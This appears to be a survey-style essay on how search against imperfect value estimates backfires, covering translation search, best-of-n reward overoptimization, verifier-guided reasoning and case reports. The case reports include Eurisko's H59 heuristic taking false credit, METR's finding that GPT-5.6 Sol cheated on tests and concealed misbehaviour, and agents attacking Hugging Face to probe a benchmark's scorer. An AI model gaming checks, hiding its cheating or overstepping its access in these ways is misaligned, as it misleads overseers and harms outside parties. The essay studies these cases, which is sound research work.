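For more than half the sentences, the translation with the highest score contained no words. Developers hadn't noticed because their searches almost never found this empty translation. Suppose the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to ending the translation immediately. A good translation of 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a total probability of about 1 in 44,000, so the empty translation scores 44 times higher. But a beam search that keeps ten partial translations discards the empty one at the first step if ten possible first words each have a probability above 1 in 1,000, so it never compares the empty translation with the finished one.

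The problem was worse for longer sentences, because each token in a translation lowers its score. For nearly all sentences of more than 40 tokens, the best-scored translation was empty. A stronger model reduced the problem, but its best-scored translation was still empty for 25.8 per cent of sentences.

Stahlberg and Byrne tried to correct the bias towards short translations. When they set a minimum length of a quarter of the original sentence, many of the highest-scoring translations were still far too short. Dividing the score by the length corrected the lengths, but exact search then reached a BLEU of 36.4, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search on the same sentences. When they set the length to that of the beam search translation, exact search matched beam search at 37.0. It did better, at 37.9, only when they set the length to that of the human translation, which a working translation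 system doesn't have.

These figures describe models from 2018 and 2019. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, shows that quality starts to decline well before search becomes exact. With one model, quality peaked when the system kept ten partial translations, and keeping more made the output too short. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) extended exact search to find the whole group of top-scoring translations, which reveals more about a model's errors than the single highest-scoring one does.

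### Choosing the best of n responses

A simpler kind of search, *best-of-n*, draws n complete responses from a language model and returns the one with the highest score. Researchers measure how far this moves the output from the original model by the KL divergence, which equals

log n − (n − 1)/n

if no two responses tie. To see why, let u be the fraction of the model's responses that score lower than a given one. For an ordinary response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, u is below x only if all n responses are, which has probability xⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density, log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u), and the average of log u is −1/n.

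For n = 1,000 the divergence is 5.91 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. Each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what such selection does to true reward. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then selected responses by a proxy's score and checked them with the gold model. With d as the square root of the divergence, the average gold score followed

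R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls, reaching its starting level again at twice that distance. The table shows the curve for α = 1 and β = 0.3, which are values chosen for illustration.

| n | Divergence (nats) | d | True reward R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
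| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000, which is much stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so selecting responses with them did less harm. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. When they used a larger language model to write the responses, the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as with the smaller one.

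If the proxy's errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold score would never have fallen. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because strong selection finds responses unlike those the proxy learned from. They also trained language models against the same proxies by reinforcement learning. The gold score again rose and fell, but at much larger divergences, so knowing a safe divergence for one method is little help in predicting a safe one for another.

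The gold model's scores are also imperfect. One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, the proxy chose a response about a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it chose one about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The curves show how the proxy's score departs from the gold model's, and people might have disagreed with both.

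### Since 2022

The 2022 experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, which are several generations old. Researchers have since seen the same rise and fall on tasks with checkable answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward model can't influence which answer is correct, so the decline can't be due to a misled judge.

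*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the amount of training data to the formula. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, performance grew roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted divergence. Once K exceeds log M, up to a constant factor, further selection brings no more improvement. Raising that ceiling is expensive. A developer who goes from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by only about 41 per cent.

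Developers usually grade a reward model by its average accuracy, but a search that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses depends on the model's accuracy in roughly the top thousandth. *Whether or Where?* (2026) calls this a blind spot. It concludes that the tail of the scores determines whether best-of-n can backfire, as the theorems about heavy-tailed errors would suggest, and that the scores' correlation with true quality determines the n at which this happens.

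*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one remedy, *soft best-of-n*, in which the agent picks a response at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely. If three responses score 3, 2.8 and 2.5, it might pick them with probabilities of 49, 33 and 18 per cent. If the top response is overrated, the agent then picks it about half the time instead of always. Like a quantilizer, the agent accepts a somewhat lower score to depend less on any one estimate.

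*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested search guided by a learned score on models that choose a robot's actions from images and instructions. Choosing from more candidates favoured actions whose scores were too high. With 75 candidates, soft selection, which adds randomness to the choice, was only a "modest mitigation". Too much randomness wasted useful information in the scores, and too little made the choice follow their errors. The best amount depended on the type of error and on whether the researchers measured safety or task success.

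Other remedies lower the scores of unfamiliar responses or restrict selection to familiar ones. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a variant of best-of-n that provably eliminates reward hacking, but says the variant may be too conservative in practice. "From Curiosity to Caution" also describes earlier restrictions as too conservative, because some unfamiliar responses are better than the familiar ones.

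### Searching over steps of reasoning

Best-of-n scores only finished responses, but a language model that solves a problem in steps can also search at each step. It writes several continuations, a second model called a *verifier* scores them, and the search continues from whichever score highest. The verifier's scores are the value estimates in this search.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared this search with generating many independent solutions. The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models and two problem sets, GSM8K and the harder MATH. One kind of verifier estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and another judged whether each step was correct. At every step, the search generated eight candidate continuations for each partial solution it kept.

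They measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one of the final solutions was correct. With a single solution, guided search was clearly better than independent sampling. On GSM8K, search with the step verifier led by more than 20 percentage points with one solution but trailed with 16. On MATH, independent sampling overtook search with the outcome verifier with only four solutions. The next table gives the lead of guided search on MATH, in percentage points, for one of the models.

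| Difficulty | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Step verifier, 1 solution | Step verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with no level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The search's advantage was largest on problems of medium difficulty. Yu and colleagues note that this agrees with a 2024 study by Snell and colleagues. With 32 solutions, the search's disadvantage was generally larger on harder problems, where a shortcut to the answer would be most useful.

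The verifier caused most of the failures. Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times to see which could still lead to the right answer. In 77 to 89 per cent of the problems that outcome-guided search failed to solve, it had at some step discarded every partial solution that could still succeed. Writing 32 independent solutions avoids this because it doesn't discard any partial solutions.

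Guided search mostly continued to improve as it kept more solutions, but more slowly than independent sampling. This is a weaker result than a decline in true reward. A decline did appear in some cases when the search kept only eight solutions and the verifier had more candidates to choose from. Coverage also makes independent sampling look better than it is, because someone still has to find the correct solution among the 32. Coverage equals accuracy only if a reliable check exists, as in computer-verified proofs.

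Yu and colleagues tested two ways to rely less on the verifier, and measured how often the search kept at least one workable solution. The first method chose candidates at random, favoring higher-scoring ones. It raised this rate by up to 6 percentage points on MATH, and by up to 12 when the test problems were of a difficulty level missing from training. Randomness helped more when the verifier was less reliable. In the second method, the model finished each partial solution once and the same verifier scored the result. This worked best when the search ignored the verifier's original score for the partial solution, but the gain on MATH was only 1.7 points. Neither test shows how many more problems the complete search would have solved.

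*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes methods that also base the decision on more evidence. One takes a majority vote among the answers of the surviving solutions, so a single overrated solution can't determine the answer by itself. Another combines a verifier that judges finished solutions with one that judges steps, which may help if they make different mistakes. Voting doesn't help if the verifier has already discarded every correct solution.

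A search may also have to keep a very large number of solutions to avoid discarding the right one. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs examples where this number doubles with every two additional steps. In one with 40 steps, keeping half a million wouldn't be enough. These are deliberate worst cases, so they don't show how often ordinary problems behave this way.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) defines the score of a partial solution as the probability of reaching the correct answer from there, and makes scores comparable between different lines of reasoning. Its lead over other scoring methods widened as the search grew from 4 to 100 samples. Yu and colleagues compared guided search with independent sampling, so the two results are compatible. The widening lead suggests that the point where search stops helping depends partly on how developers train the verifier.

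### When more search still helps

More search is safest when the agent can check its final choice exactly. Suppose a language model solves a problem correctly in 2 per cent of its attempts. In another 0.2 per cent, it makes a mistake that a verifier scores above any correct answer. The verifier scores all other mistakes below the correct answers. The table shows how often best-of-n succeeds with an exact check and with this verifier.

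| Attempts | Success with an exact check (%) | Success with the verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 18 |
| 100 | 87 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 14 |

Further attempts can only help when the search uses an exact check. With the verifier, they help until about 120 attempts, when most searches have found a correct answer and few have found the overrated mistake. After that, the search becomes increasingly likely to find the mistake and select it. A developer who tested only 10 attempts would see no difference between the verifier and the exact check.

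Chess programs can check positions near the end of a game exactly, and deeper search reaches more of these positions. A translation system has no such check, so exact search found the highest-scoring translation, but the translation was no better. The programming agent has a partial check, because its timings are accurate but it can still pass its benchmark with stored answers.

Without an exact check, the outcome depends more on the kind of errors in the score. In the gradual game, deeper search helped because neighbouring positions were similar and one error rarely decided a move. Similarity doesn't help if similar options also share the same error. The translation model underrated long translations as a group, so considering more of them couldn't correct the error, but holding the length fixed kept it from affecting the choice. In a best-of-n search, the errors that matter are those in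 the highest scores, and a larger n tends to select even higher scores.

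## Case reports: Eurisko and the language-model agents of 2025 and 2026

Unlike controlled experiments, case reports come from systems that people built or tested for other reasons, where searching and learning happened together. A case report can show that an agent raised its score without doing better work, but it often doesn't show which of several possible causes was responsible.

Eurisko, a discovery program from the early 1980s, is unusually informative because it stored its value estimates as numbers that its designer could read.

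### A program that rated its own ideas

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived Eurisko in 1976 as the successor to AM, a program that found mathematical concepts by modifying short pieces of code. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes three nested loops. The program chose a topic, such as games or number theory, then a task from that topic's list, and finally a rule of thumb, or *heuristic*, to apply to the task. After each task, it reviewed what had happened, how long the work had taken and whether the task deserved another attempt.

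Each concept had a *Worth* between 0 and 1,000. Heuristics were concepts too, so they had their own Worths, and one heuristic could examine, modify or delete another.

Lenat used Eurisko to design fleets for Traveller, a science-fiction wargame in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on ships. The program simulated battles between fleets and learned from the results. The energy gun started with a Worth of 500. Over many battles, Eurisko found that a player could afford enough armour to make a ship immune to energy guns. Ships armed with these guns kept losing, and the gun's Worth fell to 100.

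Eurisko kept a separate number, MyWorth, for how useful a concept had been to its own research. The energy gun's MyWorth fell only from 500 to 400 after the program spent time comparing the gun with other weapons and learned little.

The battles corrected the estimate because the energy gun's entry in the program didn't affect who won. Eurisko still drew the wrong lesson from them, concluding that a weapon that can't hit anything at long range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thinks this is a good rule, but range wasn't the main problem with energy guns. A program with only this rule could overrate a long-range weapon that armour also stops.

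### The heuristic that took credit

H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what it was doing so well. When he monitored it, he found that whenever a new conjecture with a high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, and so gained Worth from other heuristics' work. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), an article based partly on interviews with Lenat, describes the same trick and adds that the heuristic did nothing useful.

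In this case, both the inflated estimate and the action that inflated it were visible. Nothing suggests that H59 represented credit as a goal. Eurisko produced new heuristics by modifying existing ones, and any variant that wrote its own name in the right place would gain Worth, however it had arisen. Lenat doesn't say how many variants the program tried first, so we can't tell from this case how much searching it takes to find such a trick.

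Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify.

This follows the same principle as timing a program with a clock on another machine. It can keep a heuristic from falsifying the record of which heuristic made each discovery, but it doesn't ensure that the discoveries' Worth values are accurate. A heuristic that really did produce hundreds of overrated conjectures would still gain credit for them.

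Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and the program should eliminate them. By luck, this heuristic was one of the first Eurisko eliminated, which ended the problem. If Eurisko had started with others, it could have deleted much of what it had learned.

### Why the limit of 1,000 did not prevent it

H59's Worth could never exceed twice the energy gun's starting Worth. But when Eurisko chose between heuristics that were otherwise equally suitable, it preferred the one with the higher Worth, however small the difference. If the best legitimate heuristic had a Worth of 800, H59 would win at 801 as well as at 999. If Worth were limited to 600, both could reach the limit, and the choice would depend on how the program broke ties.

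The limit would have done more if Eurisko had chosen heuristics at random, in proportion to their Worth. Suppose it had 50 heuristics, 49 with a Worth of 500 and H59 with 999. H59 would get about 4 per cent of the choices, compared with an equal share of 2 per cent. Without a limit, a Worth of one million would give it about 98 per cent. Even then, the limit would not prevent H59 from getting credit it had not earned.

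Eurisko ordered its heuristics by several criteria, including Worth, and favored rules that ran faster and applied to more specific situations. The case shows that a bounded estimate can be badly wrong, but Lenat doesn't report how much useful work H59 displaced, so we can't tell how much harm the error did. The extreme value may even have helped by drawing Lenat's attention. He might not have examined a heuristic that took less credit and reached a Worth of only 700.

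### Loopholes that served the goal

Eurisko's fleets won the national Traveller tournament in 1981 and 1982. Most players in 1981 entered about 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.

Some of Eurisko's designs exploited quirks in the rules. When a shot hit a ship's crew, the rules cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship, whereas a crew of 99 would have been cut to 10.

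Lenat calls such discoveries loopholes and says most of them have little to do with real naval design. He didn't regard them as failures, because he wanted to win the tournament. If a navy had used the same simulator to design real ships, the crew of 101 would have counted as specification gaming. The program would have behaved the same way in both cases, so an observer can't classify the behaviour without knowing what the designer wanted.

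The wins are also limited evidence of Eurisko's judgement, because Lenat corrected the program's estimates after roughly every 12 hours of computing. Each morning he reviewed the results, removed heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded the ones he liked. He gives himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 per cent.

### Doubts about Eurisko, and its recovered code

Lenat came to think that AM's success was partly a fluke. Many mathematical functions have very short definitions in Lisp, the language that AM modified, so a small change to the code often produced another meaningful concept. The same method worked badly on heuristics, whose code was much longer, until Lenat divided them into small parts. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown ask where the meaning of AM's concepts lay. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) concludes that claims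 of machine invention need tests that remove parts of a system to see what each contributes, because an observer's impression of novelty isn't enough.

Some critics also argue that several of the tricks reported in the tournament stories don't fit the published rules, and that an ordinary computer search could have found a winning fleet.

For decades outsiders couldn't check these claims against the program because Lenat kept its source code private. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding the files in a public Stanford archive in November 2023. A password had protected them until Lenat's death. seveno4's code repository, *EURISKO*, gives instructions for running the program on a modern version of its original software.

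White_Flame and seveno4 report that the program runs, but they don't report that it has produced H59 again. The recovered files may also differ from the version Lenat was using when H59 appeared. The only evidence for the story is therefore still Lenat's own account, which Johnson's article repeats without independently confirming. The story is easier to believe than the tournament stories, however, because it doesn't require great ability from the program, only that a heuristic write its name in a place the program allowed it to change.

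### A coding agent that rewrites itself

Language models have made self-modifying programs practical again. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent made up of a language model and the software that gave it tools and instructions. The agent could rewrite the software, but the language model stayed the same. At each step, the system picked an agent from its archive. That agent studied the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposed a new feature and edited its code to add it. The system then tested the new agent on coding tasks and kept it in the archive if it could still edit code.

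Each agent's benchmark score served as the estimate of how promising that agent was to modify. Agents were more likely to be picked if they had higher scores and less likely if they already had many descendants. Every agent kept some chance of being picked, which addresses the problem of underestimates that persist because an option is never tried again. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents.

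After 80 steps, the success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. They used 50 of its tasks to compare agents, then tested the first and best agents on the full benchmark.

| Agent | Success on the 50 tasks (%) | Success on the full benchmark (%) |
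|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| Best agent found | 38.0 | 30.7 |

The starting agent did equally well on both sets, but the best agent's score on the 50 tasks was 7.3 points too high. The optimizer's curse would produce this pattern, since the system had selected the best agent for its score and hadn't selected the starting agent. A score near 30 per cent on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 points from chance alone. If ten equally good agents had independent errors of that size, the highest score would be about 10 points too high on average.

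The agents read their own logs before choosing what to change, so they might instead have adapted to those particular tasks. A gap of 7.3 points is also small enough to arise by chance without any selection. Running the best agent on the same 50 tasks again would help separate these explanations. If its score fell, the agent had been lucky in the first run, but if it stayed near 38 per cent, the agent suited those tasks better than the rest of the benchmark.

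Most of the improvement was real in either case, since the agent's success rate on the full benchmark more than doubled. Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agent from each benchmark on the other one. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot tasks, nearly as many as the agent developed on Polyglot. The agent developed on Polyglot solved 24.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, only 4.5 points more than the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues see these results as evidence of general skill. The first result supports that view well, but the second suggests that much of what helps on Polyglot doesn't help on SWE-bench, where a task may involve several files.

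The design also assumes that an agent with a high coding score will be good at improving itself, which these tests don't settle. An agent could solve benchmark tasks well and still produce poor successors. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by a measure of a whole lineage's productivity. That measure is closer to an agent's ability to improve itself, but it is still an estimate, so the optimizer's curse applies to it too.

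Zhang and colleagues kept the code that picks agents and maintains the archive out of the agents' reach, much as Lenat did with his protected level. It is less clear how well they protected the scoring, because their ethics statement describes the scope of self-improvement as the agent's own code "and evaluation harnesses". An agent that could edit its own scoring code would be in the same position as H59. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that future systems could include an unmodifiable part that evaluates the rest and can halt it.

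Protecting the scoring code wouldn't help with qualities the benchmark omits. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety or robustness, the process could make agents worse in those respects from one generation to the next.

### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can also make it hard for an outside evaluator to tell what an agent can do. METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

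The model often raised its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using prohibited strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
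|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | not stated |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. According to the technology news site The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take 16 hours or longer, and discarding the cheating attempts left several of the informative long tasks with no data.

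The treatment of cheating can greatly change the model's measured horizon. Suppose the model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if METR discards those attempts and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length would be beyond the model's horizon in the first case, exactly at it in the second and within it in the third.

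None of these rules measures what the model could have done honestly. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that took a shortcut on a task it could have solved. Discarding the attempts overrates a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck, because doing so removes tasks the model would have failed. Any cheating METR missed would also count as success and make even the lowest figure too high.

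METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol's ability from other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### What the cheating says about value estimates

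Unlike Eurisko, GPT-5.6 Sol has no Worth entry that an investigator can look up. METR could read the model's written reasoning, some of which was about the test environment, but that reasoning does not directly record how highly the model rated each option.

One possible explanation is that training rewarded the model for passing tests, so it learned to give a high rating to anything that passes them. It might also have learned a habit of looking for hidden answers, which it follows without considering whether to do the work honestly instead. Or it might have misunderstood what the task allowed. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which gives some support to this last explanation. But a misunderstanding can't easily explain everything, since METR also lists concealing misbehaviour among the model's tendencies.

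An evaluator could test for misunderstanding by stating the forbidden shortcuts more clearly and measuring whether the model uses them less. It is harder to tell whether the model takes a shortcut because it assigns it a high value or out of habit, because both would lead to the same action in familiar tasks. The evaluator could vary how much the shortcut raises the score, since a model that compares options should respond to the change more than one that follows a habit.

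The rate of detected cheating is itself a proxy for the rate of actual cheating. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. It would be more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A developer who selected models for a low rate of detected cheating could favour those that conceal it better. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's choice not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training would put more pressure on the model to hide its intentions there.

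### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, not at stealing the answers.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the benchmark. Such an agent can't raise its score by doing the task better, so if it keeps searching, the only remaining ways to raise it involve the scorer. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how agents behave when honest work can succeed. It also doesn't show that the agents valued a high score for its own sake, since an agent that had only learned never to give up might have acted the same way.

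The investigators inferred motives from the agents' messages and written reasoning. They note that their data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and that they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Training records could provide better evidence. The Decoder reports in a later article that METR wants independent investigations to examine whether specific reinforcement learning runs reinforced such misbehaviour. If agents had earned reward in training for manipulating a scorer, developers could remove that reward, retrain and see whether the behaviour disappeared.
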